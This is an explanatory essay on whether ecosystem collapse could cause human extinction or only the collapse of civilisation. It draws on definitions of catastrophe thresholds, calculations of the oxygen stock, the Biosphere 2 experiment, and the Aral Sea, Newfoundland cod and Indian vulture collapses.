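# Does ecosystem collapse threaten human survival, or only human civilisation?

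## Extinction, collapse and mass death: what the words mean

An ecosystem collapses when it crosses a threshold and loses its essential structure or function, perhaps irreversibly. People depend on ecosystems for food, clean water and fertile soil, so most warnings about ecosystem collapse are also warnings about people, and they contain one of two claims. The extinction claim is that humanity could die out. The mass-death claim is that billions could die, or could lose the societies that feed and protect them, while some people survive.

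Writers often slide between human extinction and the collapse of civilisation. The Swedish non-profit Global Challenges Foundation, in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026), lists ecological collapse among the gravest risks "against human life on Earth". Its chapter on ecological collapse warns that the biosphere could lose its ability to support human life, and a paragraph later describes the danger as leaving the stable conditions "that allow civilisations and nature to thrive". A great many people could survive the loss of those conditions. The International Science Council's *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023) joins the outcomes in one phrase, "global and existential catastrophe", and warns that the risk of it is growing fast. Luke Kemp, a scholar of societal collapse, found the same habit in peer-reviewed climate papers. His *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (2023)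 points out that they call high levels of warming "existential" or "beyond catastrophic" without defining the words or tracing how the damage would cause mass mortality.

Claims of mass death and claims of extinction need different evidence. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the path to extinction into three stages, in which a disaster starts causing damage, grows to the scale of a global catastrophe, and then reaches everyone. The mass-death claim needs only the first two stages. It depends on how far harvests, fisheries and water supplies would fall, whether stocks, trade and substitutes could fill the gap, and how often states short of food go to war. The extinction claim also needs evidence about whether the failure would reach every inhabited region, how long it would last, and how small a group of survivors could recover. A model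 in which two billion people go short of food is good evidence for mass death but hardly any evidence for extinction. Proof that a few fishing villages would survive would count against extinction, but it would not show that people who depend on imported wheat would survive.

Kemp accuses Toby Ord and William MacAskill, two well-known philosophers of humanity's long-run survival, of replacing the question of whether humans would go extinct with the easier question of whether the Earth would remain habitable. Ord argues that the direct effects of climate change would not make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Kemp is right that this does not settle whether people would die out, since a species can go extinct on a planet that could still feed it. But habitability is still evidence against extinction, because as long as some land can support people, extinction needs a further cause.

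### Ecosystems and societies

Ecosystems can recover from a good deal of use unless they pass a tipping point, a threshold beyond which a change sustains itself even if the original pressure stops. A coral reef under enough stress, for example, can become dominated by algae. Some species do well there, but it no longer works as a reef. "Collapse" therefore describes the change in the ecosystem, not how many people it harmed, which could range from none to everyone who fished there.

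A planetary boundary is a limit that scientists propose as safe for human pressure on one of nine Earth-system processes, such as freshwater use or ocean acidification. The Global Challenges Foundation reports that humanity has now exceeded seven of the nine. These boundaries are not limits of survival, and about 8.3 billion people, more than ever before, are alive with seven of them exceeded.

Ecosystem collapse here means the failure of a living system from any cause, including ploughing, overfishing, pollution, invasive species, disease and climate change. Harm from climate change counts only when it comes through living things. If warm water kills a reef and the fishery fails as a result, that is ecosystem collapse. A heatwave that kills people in a city, or a rising sea that submerges a coastal district, may do just as much harm, but neither requires an ecosystem to fail. This distinction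 is hard to maintain in practice, and some of the evidence cited about ecosystems is actually about temperature. Kemp's chapter has "ecological breakdown" in its title but deals largely with climate change, because that part is the best studied and is difficult to separate from the rest.

Societal collapse is a rapid, lasting loss of a society's population, institutions and complexity, which some of its people survive. Definitions differ, however. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a research agenda on worst-case climate change, defines collapse as political fragmentation or state failure together with a fairly quick and lasting loss of capital and of the system's identity. This definition treats large-scale death as a possible consequence of collapse rather than part of it. MacAskill counts civilisation as having collapsed when society loses the ability to make most industrial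 and post-industrial technology. By that definition, the fall of the western Roman Empire was not a collapse, because Rome had no industrial technology to lose. Kemp objects that MacAskill's definition has little to do with what other scholars mean by the term.

### How many deaths make a global catastrophe

A global catastrophe is a disaster that does grave harm worldwide. Published thresholds for it differ by a factor of about two hundred.

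The lowest threshold comes from Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an essay collection that did much to establish the field. They counted a disaster with 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage as a global catastrophe, even if some region escaped unharmed, but not one with 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage, such as a major earthquake. They saw no need for a precise cut-off between those points and deliberately set none. Baum (2009), reviewing the book, nevertheless gave the definition as roughly 10 million or more deaths, or 10 trillion dollars or more of damage. By this standard, global catastrophes are a regular part of history. Bostrom and Cirkovic's list includes the Taiping Rebellion, the famine of China's Great Leap Forward, both world wars and the influenza of 1918.

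The usual figure today is much higher. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016), an earlier report in the Global Challenges Foundation's series, set it at about a tenth of the world's population, but also counted events that "have a comparable impact", as quoted by ScienceAlert. *Resetting the frame* (Rhodes, Baum and colleagues, 2016) used the same figure and noted that nobody alive today has lived through such an event. This higher threshold excludes the 1918 influenza, which killed at most about one person in twenty, according to a HuffPost article on *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*. The Black Death and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian would qualify, since each may have killed closer to one in six.

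*Climate Endgame* uses "global decimation" for the loss of 10% or more of the world's population and "global catastrophic" risk for the loss of 25%. Both terms also require severe disruption of critical systems such as food. The losses may build up over years or decades, so a slow failure of harvests could count as well as a sudden one. Kemp and colleagues chose 10% as a loss with precedents and 25% as one without, which fits the plague estimates. They call the numbers partly arbitrary and intend them as rules of thumb.

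| Source | What counts | Deaths at today's population |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Cirkovic | 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage | 10 million (0.12%) |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2016) | A tenth of humanity, or comparable impact | 830 million |
| Kemp and colleagues, "decimation" | 10% or more, with critical systems severely disrupted | 830 million |
| Kemp and colleagues, "catastrophic" | 25%, with critical systems severely disrupted | 2.1 billion |

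Other bodies give no number. The foundation's website now describes a global catastrophic risk as one that can threaten "a large part of humanity, across multiple continents". The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) defines "global risks" more loosely. They need only harm a significant share of the world's economic output, population or natural resources, so a risk can qualify without killing anyone. A high ranking in that report therefore does not mean that the forum expects mass death, let alone extinction.

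The more serious gap for the question of human survival is at the top of the scale. *Climate Endgame* has no category between a loss of 25% of humanity and extinction, so the deaths of a quarter, half and 99% of people all fall into one class. Most of the argument about ecosystem collapse concerns losses in that range. British actuaries have since published a severity scale that adds a step near 50%.

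### Extinction and the trouble with "existential"

Human extinction is the death of every human being, or of so many that the species cannot continue. Kemp and colleagues define extinction risk as the probability of that outcome within a stated period, and an extinction threat as a plausible and significant contributor to that risk. The distinction is useful here because ecosystem collapse might add to the risk of extinction without being able to cause it alone. A risk factor is anything that makes a catastrophe more likely or worse but cannot cause it alone.

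Existential risk covers extinction and also any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A societal collapse from which the survivors never recovered would qualify, and so would a worldwide tyranny that never ended. Someone who calls ecosystem collapse an existential risk may therefore mean that it could kill everyone, or only that it could leave survivors who never rebuild.

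People in the field have also used "existential" and "global catastrophic" inconsistently. Bostrom and Cirkovic treat existential risks as an especially severe subset of global catastrophic risks. GiveWell (2015), a charity evaluator, reported that the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, used "global catastrophic" for anything bad enough to worsen humanity's very long-term course, including extinction. Others in the field used that phrase only for disasters that kill a large share of humanity without ending it, and "existential" only for events that would lead directly to extinction.

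Kemp would rather drop the word "existential" from risk assessment. He criticises the best-known definition, under which an existential risk threatens to destroy humanity's long-term "potential". What counts as potential depends on one's values, and Ord, whose version Kemp examines most closely, does not specify it. Nick Bostrom, who introduced the definition, later tied it to "technological maturity", meaning the greatest feasible control over nature and the greatest feasible economic productivity. Kemp objects that saving the world's ecosystems by permanently limiting economic growth would then count as an existential catastrophe, because humanity would never reach technological maturity.

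Ord answers that humanity need not define its potential yet. It should first make itself safe, then work out what to aim for in a "Long Reflection", a worldwide philosophical conversation that might last centuries. Kemp calls this a paradox, because people would have to reduce the risks to something they cannot define until they have reduced them. That objection seems hasty, since a person can sensibly avoid being killed before choosing a career, and almost any account of what humanity might achieve requires that some humans be around. Defenders also have a practical reason for treating existential disasters as a special category. Bostrom and Cirkovic point out that nobody can recover from one, so nobody can learn from the first how to prevent the next. They avoid the word "potential" in their own definition, which refers to a permanent, drastic fall in quality of life. But they measure that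 fall against what would otherwise have been possible, so they still face much of the same difficulty.

The defence works well for extinction, because identifying extinction requires no theory of value. It works less well for the other half of the definition, the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Judging that a surviving population of 50 million farmers had permanently lost that potential would require knowing both what they could still become and what they ought to become. Kemp proposes studying the probability of extinction and of mass death separately from the ethics, which is the clearer approach for ecosystem collapse. Ecological findings cannot settle how much worse it would be for everyone to die than for nearly everyone to die, because that is a moral question.

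### From half to all

The world's population is about 8.3 billion. Losing half of it would be by far the worst disaster in recorded history, and would leave about 4.15 billion people, roughly as many as were alive in the mid-1970s. Losing 99% would leave 83 million, about the population of Germany.

One way to measure how far humanity is from extinction is to count how many times half the remaining people would have to die. After *n* halvings, 8.3 billion / 2<sup>*n*</sup> people would be left.

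| Share of humanity lost | Survivors | Halvings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5 billion | 0.15 |
| 25% | 6.2 billion | 0.4 |
| 50% | 4.15 billion | 1 |
| 90% | 830 million | 3.3 |
| 99% | 83 million | 6.6 |
| 99.99% | 830,000 | 13.3 |
| All but 1,000 people | 1,000 | 23 |

If half of humanity died, the death toll would be half that of extinction, but the population would have to halve about 22 more times to fall to 1,000, and even then humanity would not be extinct. The smallest group with a stated chance of persisting for a stated time is called the minimum viable population. Whether 1,000 people would be enough depends partly on how spread out they were, since 1,000 people in one valley have better prospects than a hundred groups of ten on different continents.

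This arithmetic shows how far the population would have to fall, but not how likely that is. The likelihood can change from one halving to the next. A famine tends to ease as people die, because each death leaves more food per survivor, and the people still alive after several halvings will mostly be those with the best land or the most stored food. Other dangers grow as numbers fall. Trade stops, nobody can make medicines or spare parts, and a bad winter that would barely affect a country can wipe out a village. A cause that acted everywhere regardless of numbers, such as a lethal poison in all the world's air, could produce all 23 halvings about as easily as one. The extinction claim therefore needs either a cause of that sort or a series of causes that keeps killing people after the first has eased.

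## What people need from other species, and what can be replaced

Nobody disputes that humanity would soon die out if every other species did, because everything people eat comes from other living things. People disagree about smaller losses, and about whether losing a function that other species perform could keep killing people however few were left, as it would have to do to cause extinction. The functions discussed most often are the supply of oxygen, fertile soil, pollination, fresh water, and the control of pests and disease.

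### Oxygen

Plants and plankton release oxygen as they build organic matter. Animals, microbes and fires later consume nearly all of that matter and use up nearly all the oxygen released, so a mature forest adds almost no oxygen to the air. The oxygen people breathe comes from a stock that built up over many millions of years.

Keeling, Powell and colleagues (2021), in *Impacts of Changes in Atmospheric O2 on Human Physiology*, put that stock at 37,125 petamoles (one petamole is 10<sup>15</sup> moles). They calculated that if all photosynthesis stopped and all the world's vegetation, soil matter and permafrost then rotted away, the stock would fall by 435 petamoles, which is 1.2%. For someone at sea level, the change would be like moving about 100 metres uphill.

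If the Earth's plants died, the oxygen in the atmosphere would last far longer than 2,000 years, because decay would stop once the dead matter ran out. The geochemist Wallace Broecker estimates in *Et tu, O2?* that plants take about 2,000 years to produce as much oxygen as the atmosphere holds. The atmosphere holds 37,125 petamoles, so they produce about 19 petamoles a year. If decay consumed oxygen at that rate, it would use 435 petamoles in 23 years, and then no dead matter would be left. After that, only rocks and volcanic gases would consume oxygen. Over long periods, their consumption must roughly match the slow geological supply of oxygen, which Catling and Zahnle (2003) put at about 0.018 petamoles a year.

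| Loss | Oxygen consumed (petamoles) | Share of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| All vegetation, soil matter and permafrost rots | 435 | 1.2% |
| People burn all fossil fuels (upper bound) | 580 | 1.6% |
| Rocks and gases react for 1,000 years with no new supply | 18 | 0.05% |

In Biosphere 2, a sealed greenhouse in Arizona, eight people were breathing air with about 14% oxygen before the managers pumped in more. The atmosphere would have to lose about 11,900 petamoles of oxygen to reach that level. All the rotting and burning in the table would remove 1,015 petamoles, and the remaining loss, at 0.018 petamoles a year, would take about 600,000 years. *Global oceanic and atmospheric oxygen stability considered in relation to the carbon-cycle* gives a smaller loss from plants and soils than the table does and a larger one from fossil fuels, but the two together would still leave the air with about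 20% oxygen.

Ecosystem collapse could kill people in many ways, but suffocation is not a realistic one. In a world without photosynthesis, people would starve long before they could suffocate. Rotting organic matter would also release about 2,200 parts per million of carbon dioxide, before the oceans absorbed any, compared with 410 in the air in 2020.

### Soil, pollinators, water and pests

Fertile soil depends on organisms that break down dead matter and return its nutrients to plants. Erosion and overuse can ruin it within decades in some places but take many centuries in others. The EcoResilience Initiative, a group that looks for the best ways to protect biodiversity, estimates that half the world's soil will last at least 1,000 years. It argues that farmers could grow crops on depleted soil indefinitely with fertiliser, irrigation and lime.

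Nitrogen is the easiest part of this to replace. Bacteria convert nitrogen from the air into a form that plants can use. Some live with plants, in about 20,000 plant species, and many others live independently. Because several species do the same job, it continues if one dies out, which is called functional redundancy. Factories can also do it through the Haber–Bosch process, which combines nitrogen from the air with hydrogen, usually from natural gas. Solar power could replace the gas. The EcoResilience Initiative put the efficiency loss from that switch at 1%, but the researcher whose work it cited replied that the 1% referred to land area and that the energy losses would be much larger. Phosphorus is an element, so nobody can manufacture it, but the group estimates that there is a 1,000-year supply. Producers currently lose 30% of the material in extraction and processing.

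Fertiliser does not replace everything that healthy soil does, such as storing water and carbon and reducing the effects of drought and flood. *A Call for Bio-Inspired Technologies* (Wanieck, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found 383 soil-related publications on technology modelled on nature, 106 of which aimed to replace some function. It concludes that science is not close to replacing what healthy soils provide. A count of papers is a rough guide to what engineers can do, but the EcoResilience Initiative gives no yields or prices for farming on ruined soil, and concedes that repairing soil is slow.

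The effects of losing pollinating insects would appear within a season. Wheat, rice and maize do not need insects, so the main supply of calories would continue, but many fruits, nuts and vegetables would become scarce. Most of the harm would come from poorer diets. People can breed crop varieties that fertilise themselves or pollinate crops by hand, though hand pollination takes a lot of labour and so is more practical in an orchard than across a continent. Wanieck and colleagues mention tiny robot pollinators, but as part of an imagined future they would not want to live in.

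Sunlight drives the water cycle, so rain would still fall after an ecosystem collapsed. But living things filter the water, slow its flow and in some regions help to produce the rain. Where vegetation dies, the bare ground reflects more sunlight, which can reduce rainfall and kill more vegetation. Treatment plants can filter water, and desalination can supply coastal cities. Shortages are more local than many warnings suggest. According to the EcoResilience Initiative, people use 75% of the available fresh water in only 2% of watersheds. But growing a person's food takes roughly a thousand times as much water as the person drinks, so desalination could supply a city's drinking water at a price that would be too high for irrigating its wheat.

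Pests and diseases can also cause harm within a season. In Ireland in the 1840s, a fungus-like blight ruined the potato crop, and bad government turned the loss into a famine. Predators, parasites and scavengers normally limit many such threats. The EcoResilience Initiative attributes hundreds of thousands of deaths to one collapse in scavenger numbers, and expects disease to be the worst kind of ecological catastrophe. Pesticides, resistant crop varieties, vaccines and sanitation can substitute for natural control, but people have to keep renewing them as pests and microbes evolve.

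### Whether the loss of species could end civilisation

Kareiva and Carranza (2018), in *Existential risk due to ecosystem collapse*, asked which planetary boundaries could be "existential", by which they meant ending civilisation as we know it. A threat that cannot end civilisation cannot end humanity either. They dismissed six: nitrogen, phosphorus, land use, aerosols, chemical pollution and biodiversity. Fertiliser run-off, for instance, has created dead zones in the Gulf of Mexico and made some Californian groundwater undrinkable, but the damage is local, and many African farms need more nitrogen. They also set aside the ozone layer, because an international treaty is already reversing the damage.

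Kareiva and Carranza doubt the danger of biodiversity loss partly because the experiments linking fewer species to poorer ecosystem function used small plots and found effects far short of catastrophe. Species are disappearing worldwide, but the number in any one place often holds steady because newcomers replace those that vanish. Kareiva and Carranza accept that losing 90% of species could plausibly be apocalyptic, but point out that nobody predicts this. They think a loss of half is plausible, but find no mechanism by which it would end civilisation if most places kept about as many species as before. Their 90% figure has no model or data behind it, so it is a guess about where the danger might begin.

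The boundaries Kareiva and Carranza do take seriously are climate change, fresh water and ocean acidification. All three directly affect food and water, their harms appear long after their causes, and each can worsen the others. Most past environmental crises corrected themselves to some extent. The London smog of 1952, for example, killed 12,000 people and led Britain to clean its air. Warming, by contrast, releases carbon from soils and forests, which causes more warming. Climate change also brings higher seas and stronger storms, while acidification weakens the coral and oyster reefs that shelter coasts from them. Kareiva and Carranza worry most about scientists' ignorance of such interactions, but they still call the probability of an apocalypse "vanishingly small".

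Dirzo, Ceballos and Ehrlich (2022), in *Circling the drain*, think that counting species misses most of the damage. A species normally consists of many local populations, which pollinate, scatter seeds or control pests where they live. As these populations shrink and vanish, people lose the services long before the species goes extinct. In a sample of 177 mammal species, just under half had lost at least 80% of their range by 2015. Their argument is a good reply to the point about stable local species counts, because a valley can keep the same number of species but lose the ones that pollinated its orchards.

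However, the same paper also reports that vertebrates, excluding birds and amphibians, weighed about 300 million tonnes in total 11,000 years ago, when there were about 4 million people. By 2015 the total was 1,850 million tonnes, of which livestock made up 76%, humans 23% and wildlife 1%. The mass of wild vertebrates had therefore fallen by about 94% while the human population rose to 7.3 billion. People evidently did not need most of those animals to survive or multiply. The same may not be true of insects, plants and soil microbes, which farming depends on far more.

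### Counting the species that people need

The EcoResilience Initiative has tried to put a number on the minimum. It assumes that each basic ecosystem service needs between 1 and 20 species in any one biome, meaning a broad type of habitat such as a savanna or a salt marsh. It then adds up the services and multiplies by the number of biomes, which is about 85 in a coarse classification and 500 in a fine one. Dividing its totals by those numbers gives the species needed in each biome:

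88 species × 85 biomes = 7,480 species

163 species × 500 biomes = 81,500 species

These totals are 0.086% and 0.94% of all living species. The group rounds the range to between 5,000 and 100,000 and concludes that 99% of species could disappear while critical services still worked in places around the globe. At projected extinction rates, it estimates that such a loss is thousands of years away.

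Its author admits several flaws. The list of services is incomplete and leaves out the supporting species that the listed ones would need. However, some species could provide several services or live in several biomes, and a biome such as a temporary salt lake would never provide every service.

Multiplying by the number of biomes is a deeper problem, because that number depends on how finely ecologists divide the world. A finer classification raises the answer without any change in what people need. Human survival also doesn't require every biome to work. If 88 species could support people in one biome, a small population there could live on those 88, and the minimum would be far below 5,000. But 88 is probably too few. It includes hardly any of the organisms that the useful species eat, live in or depend on, and one new disease could end a service that only one species provides. Backup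 species can also provide less protection than they seem to, since one heatwave could kill two bee species that do the same job.

The estimate also counts species rather than individuals. A bee species adds one to the total whether a thousand or a billion of its members are alive, although a billion bees can help feed many more people than a thousand can.

The group also argues, independently of the number, that only some greater disaster, such as a war or an engineered disease, could destroy 99% of species, and that by then people would be watching over the few species they relied on. The first claim is persuasive, but the second assumes that society would still be organised enough to watch over those species.

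### Plots with fewer species

Ecologists test the effect of plant diversity by sowing plots with different numbers of species and measuring how much grows. In the best-known of these experiments, at Cedar Creek in Minnesota, David Tilman's team sowed 168 plots with between 1 and 16 grassland species. After seven years, plots with one species had 37% as much plant matter as plots with 16. A 63% fall in the world's harvests would be disastrous for billions of people, but a small group with plenty of land could survive it.

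Results like these are hard to turn into forecasts. *Dominance, Biomass and Extinction Resistance Determine the Consequences of Biodiversity Loss* explains that experimenters usually pick the species at random and often start every plot with the same total quantity of organisms. Starting with equal quantities assumes that hardy species make up for the ones that have gone. Outside experiments, extinction is unlikely to be random and the survivors do not always compensate, so function may decline faster or more slowly than it does in the plots. Farming makes forecasting harder still, because a wheat field is close to a one-species plot, yet farmers keep it productive with fertiliser, pesticide and seed from elsewhere.

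### Biosphere 2 and other sealed habitats

Biosphere 2 was the largest attempt to support people on a small, closed set of species. Eight people lived from September 1991 to September 1993 in a sealed glass building of 12,700 square metres, which contained a rainforest, a savanna, a desert, marshes, a small ocean and a farm. It cost $200 million to build, according to The Scientist's *Biodiversity Impacts Humanity*.

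The first problem was the air. *Biospherics and Biosphere 2, mission one (1991–1993)*, an account by two of the project's creators (Allen and Nelson, 1999), reports that oxygen fell from 20.9% to about 18% in five months and to 14.2% after sixteen. The managers then added enough oxygen to raise the level to 19.5%, but it fell to 18.3% by the end. Broecker, who later became the facility's chief scientist, explains that the designers had put so much organic matter into the soil that respiration used about 30% more oxygen each day than photosynthesis produced. Bare concrete absorbed much of the resulting carbon dioxide, so plants could not use it to make oxygen. Nitrous oxide also built up, by about 40 parts per million a year, because the glass roof blocked the ultraviolet light that destroys the gas in the upper atmosphere.

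More than a third of the plant and animal species in Biosphere 2 died out, according to Macmillan's textbook chapter *A desert experiment gone awry*. The losses included all the pollinating insects and most of the vertebrates (19 of the 25 vertebrate species, according to the website ecoglobe, 2002). Cockroaches and ants flourished, and morning glory vines smothered food crops. Diseases destroyed so many of the other crops that the crew ate enough sweet potatoes to turn their skin orange. Even so, their 0.2-hectare farm supplied 81% of their food, though the diet was low in calories. A second crew of seven grew all their own food for six months in 1994.

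The soil caused the oxygen shortage in Biosphere 2, so the shortage does not prove, as people sometimes claim, that a planet with too few species would become unbreathable. The building also held very little air for the life inside it. Its plants could produce as much oxygen in one year as its atmosphere held, whereas the Earth's plants need 2,000 years to match the Earth's supply, so a small imbalance soon became dangerous. Biosphere 2 was a single building, with no second one for comparison. Still, it provides evidence that people can outlive many of the species around them, since the crew survived for two years while a third of those species disappeared. It also gives a reason for humility, because expert designers with a very large budget did not foresee which functions would fail.

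Later habitats did better with fewer species and tighter control. In the Lunar Palace 365 project in Beijing, eight volunteers took turns living in a sealed habitat of 160 square metres, four at a time, for a total of 370 days, according to *Microbiomes of air dust collected during the ground-based closed bioregenerative life support*. Plants, microbes and machinery regenerated their oxygen, water and food. *Positive mood-related gut microbiota in a long-term closed environment* reports more than 35 crops. In a 180-day test in Shenzhen, four people lived with 25 kinds of plants, though operators ventilated the cabins whenever oxygen fell below 19%, according to *Physiological Acclimatization of the Liver to 180-Day Isolation*. These projects suggest that a small group of people needs very few other species if an industrial society outside supplies the equipment and power.

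### Keeping some people alive or supporting billions

Technology can partly replace some ecosystem services, often at higher cost, in limited areas and less efficiently than nature, according to *Are Ecosystem Services Replaceable by Technology Yet?*, a review of 22 services. British actuaries and scientists at the University of Exeter are much more pessimistic. In *Planetary Solvency*, Trust, Saye and colleagues (2025) describe ecosystem services, including climate regulation, as "not substitutable" and write that technology cannot replace them once they are gone. This is wrong as a statement about every service, since factories already fix nitrogen and desalination plants already make drinking water.

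The actuaries are much closer to the truth about replacing many services for everyone at once, which Wanieck and colleagues call "unscalable". Biosphere 2 gives a rough idea of the energy required. Its generators supplied an average of 700 kilowatts, according to *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon*, or about 88 kilowatts for each crew member. Supplying 8.3 billion people at that rate would take about 730 terawatts, more than 35 times as much power as humanity now uses in total. A better design would need less, but the gap is enormous, and the figure excludes the sunlight that grew the crew's crops.

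The two sides disagree less about bare survival than their language suggests. Dirzo and colleagues write that humanity could not survive without biodiversity. That is true if all of it is lost, but it leaves open how much people could lose and still survive. On current trends, they expect civilisation to collapse and say only that the loss "could even threaten the persistence of humanity". The actuaries define "ruin" as a loss of prosperity. None of them describes how failing ecosystems would kill the last few million people.

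The main disagreement is over whether billions of people could be supported, and here the EcoResilience Initiative's case is weaker. Its author calls the species estimate "really low" for supplying services worldwide and more than enough for "a handful of humans". Yet the group concludes that the loss of species does not threaten civilisation. Its points about fertiliser, water and phosphorus are relevant to civilisation and show that substitutes exist, but it gives no costs, so they don't show that poor countries could afford them in time. It also points to the Netherlands, which is rich despite having lost most of its original biodiversity. But the Dutch can import food and animal feed from places whose ecosystems still work, which the world as a whole cannot do.

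Most substitutes also need a working industrial society. Haber–Bosch plants need fuel and spare parts, and farmers need the fertiliser delivered. If failing ecosystems broke up trade and industry, people would lose many of the substitutes when they most needed them. Most of today's population could not live without them, but a much smaller population could. The 4 million people alive 11,000 years ago lived without industry, although they had about 16 times as much wild animal life around them, by weight, as survivors would find today.

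## Ecosystem collapses on record, and whether they could spread worldwide

Biosphere 2 was an experiment, but people have also lost real ecosystems while those elsewhere kept functioning. Three well-documented cases are the drying of the Aral Sea, the end of the Newfoundland cod fishery and the collapse of India's vulture population. All three did lasting harm, but none came close to ending a society.

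### The Aral Sea

The Aral Sea, between Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, was once the world's fourth-largest inland body of water. It began to shrink in 1960 because the Soviet authorities were diverting its two rivers to grow cotton and rice. They knew the sea would dry up but thought cotton was more valuable, as Wheeler recounts in *Sea changes* (2016), a study of the fishing towns on the Kazakh shore. The remaining water grew saltier. Catches fell more than fourfold between 1961 and 1976, and the native commercial fish had died out by the end of the 1970s, according to *Changes in the Aral Sea ichthyofauna*. The sea now has 9% of its former volume.

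Estimates of the jobs lost vary widely. EBSCO, a reference publisher, puts the losses at 60,000 by the mid-1980s, including jobs outside fishing. Wheeler's archives show about 8,000 people in the fishing industry on the Kazakh side after the Second World War, of whom two to three thousand caught fish. By 1970 only about 650 still did.

The Soviet state kept many of the others in work. From the late 1970s it sent up to 5,000 tonnes of ocean fish a year by rail to the region's processing plants, and sent fishermen to lakes hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. The state fishing enterprise still employed about 2,000 people, usually losing between 500,000 and a million roubles a year. These arrangements ended with the Soviet Union, so the towns did not feel the full loss of their fishery until more than a decade after the native fish had gone. A dam has since partly refilled the northern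 part of the sea, where catches rose sixfold between 2006 and 2018, according to the Pulitzer Center.

The damage to health is harder to measure. In *Organochlorine Pesticides and Salinity in Karakalpakstan, Uzbekistan* (2025), Bartrem, Kurbanov and colleagues tested 50 water samples from the region south of the sea for pesticides, and every sample exceeded an American screening level for at least one. Anaemia, kidney disease and cancer are common there, but few studies have established which part of the disaster causes which illness. The pesticides came from the cotton fields and would have been a danger even if the sea had stayed full. Dust from the dry seabed is a more direct result of the collapse, but one of the health studies listed in *The Disappearing Lake* found no significant link between dust and lung function. Neither work gives a death toll.

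### The Newfoundland cod

Northern cod once supported one of the world's largest fisheries, with a peak catch of 810,000 tonnes in 1968. In July 1992, after the stock collapsed, the Canadian government banned commercial fishing for northern cod. Nearly 30,000 people in Newfoundland and Labrador lost their jobs, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Cod Moratorium of 1992*. Over the following decade the province's population fell by 9.8%, mainly because people left to find work.

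Nobody starved, because the province could buy food from elsewhere and the federal government paid displaced workers, at first 225 Canadian dollars a week. Fishing crews turned to snow crab and shrimp, and offshore oil production began in 1997. Schrank and Roy (2013), in *The Newfoundland Fishery and Economy Twenty Years after the Northern Cod Moratorium*, found that the fishery was by then worth much more than before the ban. But the shellfish industry needs far fewer workers, and the number of people in fish processing fell from 25,160 in 1990 to 9,214 in 2012. Unemployment in 2012 was 7.2% in the provincial capital and 18.8% on the Burin Peninsula, which was one of the most prosperous rural areas before the ban.

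The government expected the cod to recover in two years. In July 2026, Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) gave a 70% probability that the stock was in the "Healthy Zone". The department concedes that it has lowered its reference points, so the stock's status has improved more than the quantity of fish alone would justify. The campaign group Oceana Canada points out in *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* (2026) that the same quantity would have counted as critically depleted a few years ago. The Canadian quota for 2026–27 is 59,000 tonnes (Government of Canada, *Northern Cod*, 2026), about 7% of the 1968 catch.

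### India's vultures

India lost most of its vultures, a group of species rather than a whole ecosystem, but this case has the best estimate of human deaths. The country may once have had more than 50 million vultures, and farmers relied on them to dispose of dead cattle. After a patent on the painkiller diclofenac expired in the early 1990s, cheap copies came onto the market, and farmers began giving the drug to cattle in 1994. Vultures that fed on treated carcasses died of kidney failure, and within a few years more than 95% of the country's vultures were gone. Carcasses then rotted in the open or in rivers, feeding dogs and rats and polluting the water.

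Frank and Sudarshan (2024), in *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse*, compared districts that had been good vulture habitat with districts that had not. Death rates in the two groups followed similar trends until 1993, after which the vulture districts had an extra 0.48 deaths a year per 1,000 people, a rise of 4.7%. They calculate that this amounts to 104,386 extra deaths a year in a sample of 430 million people. The rate would give 206,400 if it applied to the whole sample, so the published total makes sense only if about half of those people lived in the affected districts. WWF's *How losing vultures led to 500,000 human deaths* repeats the figure of half a million, which is roughly five years of deaths at the published annual total.

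The estimate uses vulture numbers that Frank and Sudarshan inferred from range maps, because nobody had counted the birds by district. Official registers also missed about half of all deaths, so the method relies on relative changes. But other evidence fits the estimate. Sales of rabies vaccine rose sharply after 1996, and faecal bacteria in urban water more than doubled in the affected districts. The exact toll is uncertain, but the true effect is unlikely to be close to zero.

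Incinerators could have disposed of India's dead cows in place of the vultures. Frank and Sudarshan estimate that enough of them would cost about $768 million a year, roughly 1% of the $69.4 billion at which they value the lost lives. But India installed hardly any, and one in Delhi stood idle for years because farmers did not bring it carcasses. India's experience gives reason to doubt the EcoResilience Initiative's hope that people would watch over the few species they rely on. Scientists did not discover until 2004 that diclofenac was killing the vultures, and the birds have not recovered even though the government banned the drug's veterinary use in 2006.

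India's population kept growing despite these deaths. The country had about 25 births and 10 deaths a year per 1,000 people, so an extra 0.5 deaths per 1,000 slowed its growth only slightly.

### How one collapse could cause another

Newfoundland and the Aral towns, like the Netherlands, could rely on places whose ecosystems still worked, so it matters a great deal whether collapses spread.

Ecosystems can fail at the same time without affecting one another if the same thing harms them all. Schrank and Roy report that several other fish species off Newfoundland declined sharply along with the cod, although crews had hardly fished for them. Scientists disagree about how much overfishing and unusually cold water each contributed to the cod's collapse, but overfishing cannot easily explain the loss of fish that few people were catching. One of those species was capelin, a small fish that cod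 eat. Capelin collapsed in 1991 and has not returned to its earlier numbers. Cod die faster when capelin is scarce, so the food web has helped to prolong the damage that a shared cause started.

Damage can also spread from one place to another through changes in the movement of water, nutrients and dust. Trees in the Amazon draw up rainwater and release it as vapour, which wind carries inland, where it falls as rain again. Clearing forest in the east can therefore dry out forest further west. In New Zealand, people introduced mammals and wiped out the moa, a group of large flightless birds. Many other birds and plants then disappeared, and fewer nutrients reached the remaining ecosystems. Around the Aral Sea, storms carry contaminated dust from the dried-out seabed as far as 500 kilometres.

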